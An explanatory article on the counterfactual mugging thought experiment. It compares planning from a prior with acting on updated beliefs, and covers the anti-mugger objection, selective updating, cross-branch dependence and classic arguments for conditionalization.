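# Selective updating in counterfactual mugging, and the choice between planning from a prior and acting on updated beliefs

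## What is counterfactual mugging?

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose under uncertainty. A trustworthy stranger tosses a coin, sees how it lands, and asks the agent for a modest payment with nothing in return. Had the coin landed the other way, he would have given the agent a much larger sum, but only if the agent is the kind that pays when asked. Being willing to pay looks like an excellent bet before the toss, but paying afterward is simply a loss. Philosophers and computer scientists use the case to ask how far an agent should act on what it has learned about the coin, rather than carry out the plan it would have wanted before the toss.

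### The story and its stipulations

The standard version comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Omega, a being that can predict your decisions, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. Paying will change nothing else in the world. Omega also tells you that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails. Omega can predict whether you would have paid even if the coin lands heads and it never asks.

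Nesov adds conditions that rule out some easy answers. You know that Omega is honest, that it really tossed the coin, and that you really could have won the $10,000, so you can't refuse by calling the offer a scam. You will also never meet Omega again. One reader in the thread under *Counterfactual Mugging* wrote that the answer depends entirely on whether more tosses will follow. If more tosses were coming, the $100 would be an ordinary investment, but Nesov's version has only one toss.

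You also had no chance to commit yourself in advance, because you first hear of the game when Omega tells you how the coin landed. Had you known earlier, you could have signed a contract with a third party under which you lose $1,000 if you fail to pay Omega its $100. After tails, you would then pay simply to avoid the larger loss. Without such a contract, as Nesov points out, whether Omega gets your money depends only on your way of thinking.

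In a postscript, Nesov specifies that the coin is deterministic. This matters under the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. With a quantum coin, you might pay for the sake of real counterparts who saw heads. With a deterministic coin, the result is tails in nearly all branches, so hardly anyone collects the $10,000. The probability of one half therefore measures your ignorance before the toss rather than a share of the worlds that exist. The coin is still fair in the sense that matters here, despite a commenter's objection, because before the toss you had no more reason to expect one side than the other.

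As another commenter pointed out, the problem still needs to state that Omega decided to offer the bet without relying on advance knowledge of the coin flip. If Omega could foresee the result and offered the bet only when the coin would land tails, nobody could ever win the prize for heads, so nobody would gain anything by being willing to pay.

### The sum before the toss and the sum after it

Decision theorists usually rank options by expected utility, where utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calculates an act's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of the state that leads to it, then adding the results. We assume throughout that utility is linear in money, so every extra dollar is worth as much as the one before and we can do the calculations in dollars.

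| | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if Omega asks | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse if Omega asks | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The figure in the top row is Nesov's: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. The case for paying doesn't depend much on Omega being a perfect predictor. If Omega predicts you correctly with probability *q*, whether you would pay or refuse, the plan to pay is worth 0.5 × ($10,000*q* − $100). The plan to refuse is worth 0.5 × $10,000(1 − *q*), because Omega sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer and gives them the $10,000. Paying is worth more when *q* exceeds 0.505, so Omega only has to be slightly better than chance, though it is simpler to assume a perfect predictor.

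After the coin lands tails, only the tails column still applies, so you lose $100 if you pay and nothing if you don't. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* wrote that they would have agreed to the deal while the chances were .5 and .5, but added, "Now that they're 1 and 0, I have no reason to agree."

Both sides calculate correctly, but they are answering different questions. LessWrong's reference entry on the problem reports general agreement that an agent who can commit beforehand should do so. The sides disagree about what an agent should do if it never had the chance to commit.

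### Updating and planning

A *prior* is the set of probabilities that an agent holds before it makes an observation. To *condition* on the observation is to discard every possibility it excludes and rescale the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. The probability of A conditional on B is P(A and B) / P(B). *Updating* means replacing the prior with these conditional probabilities. For example, if an agent's prior gives heads and tails a probability of one half each, updating on tails changes the probability of heads to 0 and the probability of tails to 1.

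*Full updating*, the ordinary approach in decision theory, is the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected utility given everything the agent has observed. *Rationality and Success* (Greene, 2013) describes standard decision theory as requiring agents to evaluate what to do from their perspective at the time of decision. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) defines the two main schools, which differ over how to judge an act from that perspective. Evidential decision theory ranks each act by expected utility conditional on the agent's taking it, so the act serves as evidence about the world. Causal decision theory counts only what the act brings about, directly or indirectly. A follower of either theory keeps the $100 in counterfactual mugging, because once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, paying neither causes nor indicates anything good.

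The other way of choosing is to compare policies. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. In Nesov's problem you might hear "heads" or you might hear "tails, please give me $100". You have a decision to make only if you hear the request, so there are two policies to compare, which are the two rows of the table. *Policy-level optimisation* means choosing the policy with the highest expected utility under a prior, then doing what it prescribes for what you actually observe. Paying is worth $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing, so you pay. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is the best-known theory of this kind.

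An updateless agent follows a policy, which can prescribe different actions for different observations. When the agent sees that the coin landed tails, it has no doubt that it did. It uses that observation to find out which action its policy prescribes, but not to reconsider which policy is best. People sometimes wrongly take "updateless" to mean that the agent ignores its senses or persuades itself that the coin might still be heads.

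Planning from a prior and acting on updated beliefs lead to different choices here because Omega bases the heads payoff on what you would do if you heard tails. You never hear tails when the coin lands heads. An agent that has fully updated on tails therefore gives no weight to heads, the only case in which being willing to pay earns money.

### Where the problem came from

*Embedded Agency* (2019) credits the problem to Nesov, who also came up with the name and the dollar figures. The idea is somewhat older, since Gary Drescher had already discussed a variant of Newcomb's problem in *Good and Real* (2006). In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it foresees that you will leave behind a further $1,000 that you could also take. In Drescher's variant, a random event has turned out unfavorably and you can deduce that the closed box is empty, but he argues that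 it is still rational to forgo the $1,000. Drescher later described Nesov's story on LessWrong as a streamlined version of his own. Nesov's version has one prediction instead of two, and Omega tells you how the coin fell, so you don't have to deduce it.

A closer precursor appeared in the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, where a reader quoted a 2007 report by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, about a physics student there named Josh von Korff. Von Korff imagined a traveller in ancient Greece who every day meets either a beggar or a god on the road. The traveller may give the beggar a penny. The god gives the traveller a gold coin if and only if the traveller would have given a penny had there been a beggar instead. Von Korff's rule was to plan all one's future decisions to maximise expected utility as it stands now, and then stick to the plan. Under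 this rule, the traveller gives the beggar the penny.

Easwaran's contemporary account supports the report that von Korff had the core of the problem, and an answer very like policy-level optimisation, about two years before Nesov's post. His version lacked some of Nesov's stipulations. His traveller walks the road every day and knows about the gods before setting out. Von Korff pointed out that if people got their food only in this way, everyone would see the generous doing well and generosity would spread.

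The same is true of a card game that *Embedded Agency* treats as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Player A draws a card, high or low, and may show it. Player B predicts A's habits perfectly but cannot see a hidden card. B names a probability *p* that the card is high, and A loses *p*² dollars. When the card is low, A is tempted to show it and lose nothing. But if A shows every low card, B can infer that a hidden card is high, so A loses a dollar on each high card and 50 cents on average. If A never shows a card, B names *p* = ½ and A loses 25 cents every time. Hiding low cards therefore costs A 25 cents when the card is low and saves 75 cents when it is high, which is the same kind of trade Omega offers, with smaller stakes. According to LessWrong, Scott Garrabrant, who devised the game, prefers it because Nesov's version feels like an attempt to trick you, whereas here you create the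 situation yourself by wanting to keep a secret.

### Two pieces of news

Unlike the traveller and the card player, Nesov's agent doesn't know the rules before learning the outcome. This difference is easy to miss because the calculation looks the same in all three cases.

When Omega speaks, you learn that Omega is here with this game and these terms, and that the coin fell tails. You could condition on either fact without the other. Your probabilities before you learn either fact are the *original prior*. Conditioning the original prior on Omega's presence, but not on the coin, gives the *intermediate prior*. Conditioning on both gives your beliefs at the time you answer Omega.

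Suppose that before today you would have put the chance of ever meeting Omega and its game at one in a million. The advantage of paying over refusing then depends on where you stop:

| What you condition on | Chance of Omega's game | Chance of heads, given the game | Advantage of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original prior) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1/2 | about half a cent |
| Omega's presence (intermediate prior) | 1 | 1/2 | $4,950 |
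| Omega's presence and tails | 1 | 0 | −$100 |

The original prior and the intermediate prior agree that you should pay, though the stakes shrink from thousands of dollars to half a cent. Their agreement depends on an unstated assumption in the top row, that nothing else you might have met would reward or punish the same policy. An anti-mugger, a rival predictor who pays people for being disposed to refuse Omega, would break that agreement.

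The original prior is also somewhat idealised, since most people have never assigned any probability to Omega. *Embedded Agency* notes that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. This works in a Bayesian setting, where the prior already contains all the possibilities, but an agent that had never thought of Omega would have no policy for meeting it.

In Nesov's story, Omega introduces itself, explains the game and reports tails in a single speech. You are therefore never in the position of Von Korff's traveller, who wakes up every morning knowing about the game but not how the coin landed. Nesov asks you to take your point of view from before the toss, but at that time you had not heard of Omega and gave its game almost no probability. To value the policy of paying at $4,950, you have to construct a different point of view by conditioning on Omega's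 presence but not on how the coin landed. *Selective updating* means conditioning on only some of what you have observed when you choose.

MBlume, a commenter in the *Counterfactual Mugging* thread, ran into the difficulty while defending payment. He proposed that you should do whatever your past self would have committed to, given your present preferences and perfect knowledge. Then he noticed that perfect knowledge would have included knowing that the coin would land tails. For the rule to support paying, his past self had to know about Omega but not about the coin, and the rule gave no reason for including one and excluding the other. He wrote that he was sure paying was right but had trouble working out "what worlds the agent is summing over, and by what rules."

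## Why is it inconsistent to update on the predictor but not on the coin?

Another writer later turned MBlume's difficulty into an objection to paying. According to "Does UDT *really* get counter-factually mugged?", a forum post from 4 February 2017, and the discussion under it, defenders of payment must either explain why an agent that updates on meeting Omega doesn't also update on the coin, or say that the agent doesn't update, in which case all that matters is which policy is best under its original prior.

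LessWrong's archive lists the author only by the account name IAFF-User-111. The same account had posted *Learning Impact in RL* four minutes earlier. A commenter on that post calls the author David, and the post mentions discussions at MILA, an AI research institute in Montreal.

### How the dilemma arises

The post began as a request for help in checking a comment in the *Counterfactual Mugging* thread, which had suggested that UDT might not pay Omega. One reader replied that in a thought experiment we simply specify the agent's prior. A real agent, the reader said, would start from a much broader prior, and if it paid, it would be because it thought muggers like Omega more likely than anti-muggers. Another reader replied that in the story we are meant to disregard everything except Omega's game, and that this is why Omega is trustworthy.

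The author objected that an agent can come to believe in Omega only after meeting it. An agent that follows UDT carries out the policy that was best under the probabilities it had before that meeting, or even before it learned anything about the world. At that stage it had no reason to be sure that Omega existed, however trustworthy Omega later turned out to be.

The usual argument for paying gets its figure of $4,950 by giving Omega's presence a probability of 1 and heads a probability of ½, and it is hard to justify both. If an agent should choose its policy using the probabilities it had before it observed anything, heads has a probability of ½, but Omega's presence can't have a probability of 1. If the agent should update on seeing Omega, Omega's presence has a probability of 1, but heads has a probability of 0, because Omega has just said that the coin landed tails. The coin's result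 is also no less certain than the terms of the game, since the agent learned both from the same honest speaker in the same speech.

The problem is easy to overlook because we usually assume that an agent's prior matches the probabilities in the decision problem, as Abram Demski points out in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). Taken literally, this means that the agent came into existence with that prior and went straight into the problem. Demski finds this unrealistic and asks how the agent got the correct prior. An agent that did begin life certain of Omega's game and unsure about the coin would face no dilemma, because its original and intermediate priors would be the same. It would pay, and paying would be the best plan under its only prior. Every other agent has to learn that Omega exists, and conditioning on that is an update like any other.

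### The anti-mugger

The dilemma affects what you do only if the original prior and the intermediate prior favour different policies. They can do so if the original prior includes an *anti-mugger*, another predictor that pays $10,000 to agents who would refuse to pay Omega and nothing to agents who would pay.

The anti-mugger first appeared in the thread under Nesov's 2009 post, where a commenter called Caspian named it "No-mega". No-mega, which is as trustworthy as Omega, describes Omega's game to you and predicts what you would have done if you had never met No-mega and Omega had asked you for $100. If you would have refused, you get $10,000. No-mega gives you no choice, so your winnings depend entirely on how you would have treated Omega.

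Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, noticed that it matters which version of you No-mega asks about. He said he would get the money only if No-mega asked about the version of him that knew about No-mega. This complication doesn't arise for an agent whose prior includes both predictors, because it takes both into account before it meets either.

Another reader asked whether the example had a point, and was told that a predictor who rewards refusers could exist just as easily as one who rewards payers. The best commitment would then depend on which kind you expect to meet. Nesov replied that you only need to commit to paying the $100 in exactly the situation he described, not to anyone who asks. But this doesn't answer the objection, because the other predictor rewards people who would refuse in exactly that situation.

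A different defence was that Omega's existence is given, since once Omega appears, its probability is about 1, while the probability of No-mega is still tiny. One commenter objected that a follower of UDT isn't supposed to update, and offered two possibilities. You could choose your policy using the prior you held before you knew which predictor you would face. Or you could choose it knowing both that you are facing Omega and that the coin landed tails, in which case paying only loses you money.

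This cruder version of the dilemma leaves out the position that defenders of payment actually hold, which is to take Omega as known and the coin as open, so it can't show that anything is wrong with that position. *Does UDT *really* get counter-factually mugged?* (2017) asks instead why an agent that updates on Omega would not also update on the coin. It also treats choosing by the original prior as what UDT requires, whereas the commenter in the older thread thought it obviously wrong to choose by an old prior when you have better information.

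Caspian also described a case in which you know the odds in advance. You have a magic box with a number *p* written on it. When you open the box, No-mega comes out with probability *p*. Otherwise Omega comes out and tosses its coin. Before you open the box, you may commit yourself to paying Omega or refusing. A commitment to pay is worth $4,950 on average if Omega comes out, and a commitment to refuse is worth $10,000 if No-mega does. You should therefore commit to paying if 4,950(1 − *p*) is greater than 10,000*p*, which holds when *p* is below about 0.331. (A commenter who worked this out got 9/29, or about 0.310, by setting Omega's demand at a tenth of the prize instead of a hundredth.)

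It is clear which probabilities to use for the box, because you commit when you know about both predictors but have met neither. In Nesov's story, you are never in that position.

### The same decision from three standpoints

In 2020 a LessWrong contributor gave a numerical example of the disagreement, hoping to show that UDT doesn't recommend paying. In the example, your original prior gives probability 0.25 to Omega with a coin that lands heads, 0.25 to Omega with a coin that lands tails, and 0.5 to the anti-mugger. Exactly one of the two predictors exists, and it predicts you perfectly.

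Under the original prior, paying is worth 0.25 × $10,000 − 0.25 × $100 = $2,475. Refusing earns money only from the anti-mugger, so it is worth 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000. When you meet Omega, you can rule out the anti-mugger, and the probabilities of heads and tails rise to one half each. When you learn that the coin landed tails, you can rule out heads too.

| Standpoint | Omega, heads | Omega, tails | Anti-mugger | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
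|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prior | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | $2,475 | $5,000 |
| Intermediate prior | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | $4,950 | $0 |
| After tails | 0 | 1 | 0 | −$100 | $0 |

An agent that updates fully uses the bottom row and refuses to pay, because paying can no longer earn it anything. An agent that chooses the best policy under its original prior uses the top row and also refuses, because it expects to gain more from the anti-mugger than from Omega. Both agents treat the two pieces of news alike, since the first updates on both and the second on neither. Only an agent that updates on the predictor but not on the coin uses the middle row and pays.

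Selective updating doesn't always favour paying. Suppose the coin toss happens whichever predictor exists, and you condition on tails but not on Omega's presence. Omega and the anti-mugger then each have a probability of one half, so paying is worth −$50 and refusing is worth $5,000. Of the four ways to treat the two facts, only one leads you to pay. An agent free to choose which facts to condition on could therefore choose whether to pay.

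Heads matters to your decision only because a predictor decides whether to pay you by working out what you would do if Omega asked you for $100. The same is true of the anti-mugger. Once Omega has told you about the coin, you know that neither possibility is real, and Omega wouldn't ask you for the money in either of them. So the fact that Omega's prize is part of the bargain, while the anti-mugger has nothing to do with it, is no reason to count only heads.

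A reader of the 2020 example argued that once you have seen Omega, your choice has no influence over worlds that contain the anti-mugger. The contributor answered that by the same reasoning, once you have seen tails, your choice has no influence over the world where the coin landed heads. The reader clarified that the argument was about anti-muggers who don't care how you treat Omega, and accepted that your choice does affect what you are paid by those who do care. The reader still thought that anti-muggers who care deserved much less weight, because a full description of them has to include Omega and is therefore more complicated. This may be a good reason to pay, but it is a claim about the original prior, so the reader is no longer arguing that meeting Omega settles the matter.

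Another participant, who defended the usual treatment of the problem, conceded that UDT gives no reason to set aside what you know about the coin but keep what you know about Omega, since UDT is meant to set aside everything you know. This participant kept the knowledge about Omega because that leaves a problem we can solve.

The probabilities in the 2020 example are absurdly high, but only their ratio matters to the comparison. If Omega's game and the anti-mugger each have a probability of one in a million, paying is worth about half a cent and refusing is worth one cent, so refusing is still better. Paying is better if the anti-mugger is less than about half as likely as Omega. The original prior doesn't have to favour refusal, either. A predictor who gave $50,000 to people who would pay Omega could make paying the better choice. The 2020 example shows only that the original prior and the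 intermediate prior can favour different choices, and that someone who relies on the intermediate prior needs to say why.

### What the selective updater gives up

If a hundred people were split among the three situations in proportion to the original prior, 25 would face Omega with the coin landing heads, 25 would face Omega with it landing tails, and 50 would face the anti-mugger. If they all update selectively, the heads group collects $250,000, the tails group loses $2,500, and the anti-mugger group gets nothing, for a total of $247,500. If they all follow one of the even-handed rules, the anti-mugger group collects $500,000 and nobody else gains or loses anything.

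The selective updater can do this calculation too. Before it meets either predictor, it expects to make $2,475 if it chooses as usual, and $5,000 if something prevents it from paying Omega. It would therefore pay up to $2,525 for a contract or device that reliably stopped it from paying Omega, provided the predictors took this into account. After the coin lands tails, paying Omega is a certain loss of $100, so by its current beliefs, having someone stop it would be worth up to $100.

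In Nesov's original story, an agent that plans from its prior also hands over $100 that it knows it will never get back, but paying was part of the best plan under the probabilities it started with. For the selective updater in the 2020 example, paying was the worse policy before it met Omega and the worse act after it heard about the coin. Because Omega delivered all the news in one speech, the agent never held beliefs that made paying the better choice.

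### In what sense is this inconsistent?

Selective updating doesn't involve a logical contradiction. The agent doesn't believe both that the coin landed tails and that it landed heads. The intermediate prior obeys the rules of probability, and an agent can use it to rank policies. An agent could start with the intermediate prior without contradicting itself, so reaching it by selective updating isn't contradictory either.

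Updating on the predictor but not on the coin is inconsistent because it treats two facts differently without explaining why. People often have good reasons to set some information aside. A judge might tell a jury to consider the fingerprints but ignore the confession because the police obtained it by threats. If the judge couldn't point to any relevant difference between the two, we would suspect that the instruction was meant to produce a particular verdict.

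In the 2020 example, the unexplained difference in how the agent treats the predictor and the coin also leads to *dynamic inconsistency*, meaning that an agent's later choice departs from the plan it earlier judged best, though its preferences have not changed. Under its original prior, the selective updater judges refusing Omega to be the best plan, but it pays when Omega turns up, even though it values money just as much as before.

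Full updaters can be dynamically inconsistent too. In Nesov's story without an anti-mugger, paying is the best plan before the toss, but a full updater refuses after it. With the anti-mugger, a full updater sticks to the best plan only because its updated beliefs happen to favour the same act. So dynamic inconsistency can't be the whole objection to selective updating unless it is also an objection to full updating. Only an agent that always follows the best policy under its original prior is guaranteed to avoid dynamic inconsistency.

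A full updater can at least justify abandoning its earlier plans by saying that it has learned something since it made them. The selective updater can't give this justification, because it has learned how the coin landed but ignores that when choosing. It also can't claim to be following its earlier plan, which was to refuse to pay.

The dilemma therefore shows that anyone who takes Omega as known and the coin as open needs a reason for treating them differently, though it leaves open whether there is one. The reason would have to be a difference between Omega's presence and the coin that bears on how an agent should choose. It wouldn't help to say that paying is obviously right and that this treatment leads to paying, because whether to pay is what's in dispute.

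A good reason would also have to apply when the results are unwelcome. Suppose that the probabilities are the same as in the 2020 example, but Omega offers only $50 on heads and the rival predictor gives $10,000 to people who would pay Omega. Under the original prior, paying is worth $4,987.50 on average and refusing is worth nothing. Under the intermediate prior, paying loses $25 on average. Someone who believes that an agent should update on Omega's presence but not on the coin therefore has to refuse, even though paying is much better under the original prior.

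## When do planning and updating give the same answer?

Following a plan you made in advance usually leads to the same act as deciding from your updated beliefs. If you planned to take an umbrella on hearing a forecast of rain, and you then hear one, you will take the umbrella either way. The two methods can give different answers only if there is *cross-branch dependence*, meaning that the payoff in one possible world depends on what you would do after an observation you make only in another. Without it, planning from the original prior, updating fully and updating selectively all lead to the same act.

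### The proof

Suppose there are finitely many possible worlds, and in each world you make one observation and then choose one act. The observations sort the worlds into groups that don't overlap. Let P(*w*) be the prior probability of world *w*, which stays the same whatever policy you adopt, and let *u*(*w*, π) be your utility in *w* if your policy is π. The prior value of the policy is a sum over all the worlds:

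V(π) = Σ P(*w*) · *u*(*w*, π)

As it stands, your utility in a world could depend on the whole policy, including what it prescribes for observations you don't make in that world. Now assume that there is no cross-branch dependence. If you observe *o* in world *w*, your utility there depends only on *w* and on π(*o*), the act that your policy prescribes for *o*. We can then collect the worlds by observation:

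V(π) = Σ over observations *o* of [ Σ over worlds *w* in *o* of P(*w*) · *u*(*w*, π(*o*)) ]

The act you take on observing *o* appears only in the bracket for *o*, so changing it doesn't affect any other bracket. You therefore get the best policy by maximizing each bracket separately.

Within the bracket for *o*, each P(*w*) equals P(*o*) · P(*w* | *o*). The bracket is therefore P(*o*) multiplied by the expected utility of the act given *o*. Since P(*o*) is the same positive number for every act, it has no effect on which act is best. The best policy prescribes, for each observation, the act that a full updater would choose on making it. (If several acts tie, either way of choosing permits any of them. The result doesn't cover observations with a prior probability of zero, because V ignores what you do on them.)

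Wei Dai's *Why (and why not) Bayesian Updating?* points out that dividing by the probability of what you have learned never changes the ranking of your options. You could discard the worlds you have ruled out, leave the other probabilities as they were, and still make the same choices, though your probabilities would add up to less with every observation. A commenter replied that people who plan searches already calculate this way. If a map starts with 10,000 points spread over the search area and fruitless searching reduces the total to 1,000, the low total is a useful hint that the missing object may be somewhere else.

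The proof also covers selective updating. Suppose you condition on only part of what you have observed and then choose the best policy under the resulting probabilities. Conditioning removes some worlds and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by the same number. All the worlds that fit your full observation remain, so the bracket for that observation still ranks the acts in the same order. Without cross-branch dependence, you will therefore do the same thing whichever of the observed facts you update on.

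In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz contrasts a planning perspective with an implementation perspective. He formulates a principle that you could rationally settle on a plan in advance if and only if you could rationally carry it out, choice by choice. The proof shows that, in problems with one choice in each world and no cross-branch dependence, this principle holds for anyone who updates by conditioning, chooses rationally at every point and knows in advance that they will do both. Counterfactual mugging shows that the principle can fail even for such an agent when there is cross-branch dependence.

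### Two buttons

A participant in the 2020 discussion of anti-muggers gave an example with a red button and a green button. Your prior gives a probability of 75% to finding a sign that offers you $5 for pressing red, and 25% to finding one that offers you $5 for pressing green. The signs are truthful, and we can assume that the other button pays nothing. There are four policies:

| Policy | Payoff if the sign names red | Payoff if the sign names green | Prior value |
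|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button that the sign names | $5 | $5 | $5.00 |
| Always press red | $5 | $0 | $3.75 |
| Always press green | $0 | $5 | $1.25 |
| Press the other button | $0 | $0 | $0 |

When the sign names green, an agent that follows the best policy presses green, although its prior still gives three times as much weight to the worlds where the sign names red. Those worlds don't count against pressing green, because in them the agent would see a different sign and press a different button. Pressing green adds 0.25 × $5 = $1.25 to the policy's expected payoff, and pressing red adds nothing. A full updater compares $5 with nothing and makes the same choice.

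The participant concluded that UDT can act as though it had updated, and suggested that meeting Omega has a similar effect on worlds containing an anti-mugger. But this holds only for anti-muggers whose actions don't depend on whether you would pay Omega, since they add the same amount to the value of paying and the value of refusing.

Suppose we add a perfect predictor to the button example, so that your payoff also depends on what you would have done if the sign had been different. Whenever the sign names red, the predictor gives you a further $10 if you would have pressed red on seeing the green sign. Always pressing red is now worth 0.75 × $15 = $11.25, while pressing the button that the sign names is still worth $5. An agent that plans from its prior will therefore press red even when the sign names green, while a full updater will press green. Both agents see the same sign and learn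 as much from it as before.

### Where the sum fails to split

In counterfactual mugging, your response to Omega's request affects both the heads and tails parts of the sum. Under the intermediate prior, ignoring anti-muggers for now, paying contributes −$50 through tails and +$5,000 through heads, but a full updater counts only the tails part.

A large prize on heads wouldn't have this effect by itself. If Omega gave $10,000 to everyone when the coin landed heads, the prize would add $5,000 to the prior value of both paying and refusing. Paying would still lower that value by $50, so an agent that planned from its prior would refuse.

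More generally, changing only what your policy prescribes for observation *o* has two effects on V. The *local effect* is P(*o*) multiplied by the change in expected utility given *o*, and a full updater considers only this effect. The *cross-branch effect* is the change in utility in all the other worlds, weighted by their prior probabilities. Planning and full updating disagree only when the cross-branch effect has the opposite sign and is larger in size, so cross-branch dependence doesn't guarantee disagreement. If Omega's prize were $60, for example, the local effect of paying would be −$50 and the cross-branch effect only +$30, so both kinds of agent would refuse.

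The same calculation shows what the selective updater leaves out when there is an anti-mugger. Take the 2020 example, where the original prior gives 0.25 to Omega with heads, 0.25 to Omega with tails and 0.5 to the anti-mugger. Changing your policy from refusing to paying has these effects:

| World | Kind of effect | Change in prior value |
|---|---|---|
| Omega, tails | Local | −$25 |
| Omega, heads | Cross-branch | +$2,500 |
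| Anti-mugger | Cross-branch | −$5,000 |

An agent that plans from its original prior adds all three rows and gets −$2,525. A full updater counts only the local effect. The selective updater counts the local effect and the $2,500 from heads but leaves out the $5,000 it would have received from the anti-mugger.

### The card game again

Cross-branch dependence can arise without a being like Omega. In the card game from *Embedded Agency*, player B names a probability *p* that player A's card is high, and A loses *p*² dollars. B loses *p*² dollars if the card is low and (1 − *p*)² if it is high. If B thinks the chance of a high card is *q*, B minimizes its expected loss by honestly naming *p* = *q*. B can't see A, but is good at reasoning about how A plays.

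If B works out A's policy correctly, A's losses are as follows:

| A's policy | Loss on a high card | Loss on a low card | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide every card | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |
| Show every card | $1 | 0 | 50¢ |
| Show low cards, hide high ones | $1 | 0 | 50¢ |
| Show high cards, hide low ones | $1 | 0 | 50¢ |

The amount A loses by hiding a high card depends on what A would have done with a low one. A full updater with a low card considers only the 25 cents it can save by showing the card. An agent that plans from its prior also counts the extra 75 cents that a policy of showing low cards would cost it when it has a high card.

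Planning and updating can give different answers even if B is an imperfect predictor. Suppose B works out A's policy with probability *r* and otherwise names one half for any hidden card. Showing low cards and hiding high ones then costs A an average of ½ × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/4) dollars, which is more than 25 cents if *r* is greater than one third. If *r* is zero, A's policy doesn't affect B's guess, so there is no cross-branch dependence and both kinds of agent show low cards.

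### What the arguments for conditioning assume

Philosophers have offered several proofs that rational agents update by conditioning. The best-known ones rely on an assumption that rules out cross-branch dependence, so they do not show that agents should fully update in counterfactual mugging.

*Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) gives a short proof of a theorem that Peter Brown published in 1976. An agent knows that it will learn which of several mutually exclusive propositions is true, and that it will then choose the act with the highest expected utility by its new beliefs. It must decide now how to revise its beliefs in each case. Brown showed that, by its present beliefs, the agent expects to do at least as well by conditioning as by any other rule, and strictly better in some decisions. The proof groups the possible worlds by what the agent learns in them, shows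 that conditioning leads to the best act within each group, and sums over the groups. This is the same agreement result, used here to argue for conditioning.

Brown's proof requires a utility for each act in each world. It treats the utility of an updating rule in a world as the utility of the act the rule leads to in that world. This setup cannot represent a payoff on heads that depends on what the agent would do on tails.

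If we include Omega's prediction in the description of each world, utility again depends only on the world and the act, but the probabilities of the worlds now depend on your policy. For example, in a world where the coin landed heads and Omega predicted payment, you receive $10,000 whatever you do. If you are the kind of agent that pays, a world in which a perfect predictor expects you to refuse has a probability of zero. Brown's proof uses the same prior probabilities to evaluate every updating rule, so it still doesn't apply.

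*What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?* (Pettigrew 2019) sets out the same argument alongside one that Hilary Greaves and David Wallace published in 2006. Greaves and Wallace replaced practical utility with epistemic utility, a measure of how good it is to hold certain beliefs given what is true. They assumed a measure by which an agent, whatever its probabilities, expects them to do better than any alternative, and proved that the agent maximises its expected epistemic utility by planning to condition. In their argument, the value of an updating rule in a world is the epistemic utility of the beliefs it requires there, and doesn't depend on what the agent would have believed on different evidence.

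This assumption is reasonable in counterfactual mugging, because the accuracy of your beliefs if the coin lands heads doesn't depend on what you would believe if it landed tails. Greaves and Wallace's argument therefore gives you a good reason to be certain of tails once Omega has told you. But it doesn't follow that you should keep the $100, since an agent that plans from its prior can be just as certain of tails and still pay. To threaten the argument, a predictor would have to make some proposition true or false when the coin lands heads, depending on what you would have believed if it had landed tails.

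A *Dutch strategy* argument tries to show that anyone who doesn't condition will accept a series of bets that leaves them worse off whatever happens. In Pettigrew's version, your gain from an option depends only on the world and the option, so no bet can pay on heads according to what you would do on tails.

Brown's argument is also awkward for someone who refuses to pay, because it ranks updating rules by how well the agent expects to do under its *prior*, before it has learned anything. By that standard, if there is no anti-mugger, being disposed to pay Omega is better than being disposed to refuse. As Pettigrew explains, the argument directly supports only a plan or disposition to condition. One common way to reach a conclusion about how you should actually update is to add the premise that rationality requires you to follow through on your plan. Pettigrew has rejected that premise, but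 anyone who accepts it for plans about what to believe needs a reason not to accept it for a plan to pay Omega.

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that if you can look at evidence at no cost before choosing an act, looking never lowers your expected utility, and raises it if there is some chance that the evidence will change your choice. In the button example, you can expect $3.75 if you press a button without reading the sign and $5 if you read it first. Reading the sign helps because you can then choose the best act for each possible sign, instead of one act for all of them.

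In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms states the proof's assumptions. The state of the world and the act must together determine the outcome. Looking must not change the state in any relevant way, and the acts available afterwards must be equivalent to those available before. You must also know that you will condition on what you find and choose accordingly. His example of looking that changes the state comes from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is.

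The card game violates the requirement that the acts be equivalent. Suppose A decides whether to hide the card without looking at it, and B knows this. A hides it, B names one half, and A loses 25 cents. If A is a full updater and looks first, A will show low cards and so lose 50 cents on average. Looking is free, but it increases A's average loss by 25 cents because A loses more by hiding a high card after looking at it than by hiding one unseen. An agent that plans from its prior loses nothing by looking, since it can still hide every card.

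Skyrms shows that the theorem also fails for evidential decision theory in a version of Newcomb's problem. The predictor offers you a peek into the closed box before you choose, and is just as accurate with people who peek. Whatever an evidential decision theorist sees, it will take both boxes, which is evidence that the closed box is empty. It therefore prefers not to look. If the predictor were right 60% of the time, an evidential decision theorist would expect $600,000 from taking only the closed box without peeking, but $401,000 from peeking and taking both.

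Paolo Ghirardato's argument includes the assumption as an explicit axiom. According to Dai, Ghirardato gave seven axioms that are necessary and sufficient for an agent to maximise expected utility and update by conditioning. Under one of them, which he called "Consequentialism", your preferences after learning something can't depend on what your strategies would do in the cases you have ruled out. Dai pointed out that counterfactual mugging violates this axiom. Someone who pays Omega does so because of what the policy of paying would have earned on heads. We therefore can't use Ghirardato's theorem to decide whether paying is a mistake, since anyone who thinks you should pay will reject the axiom.

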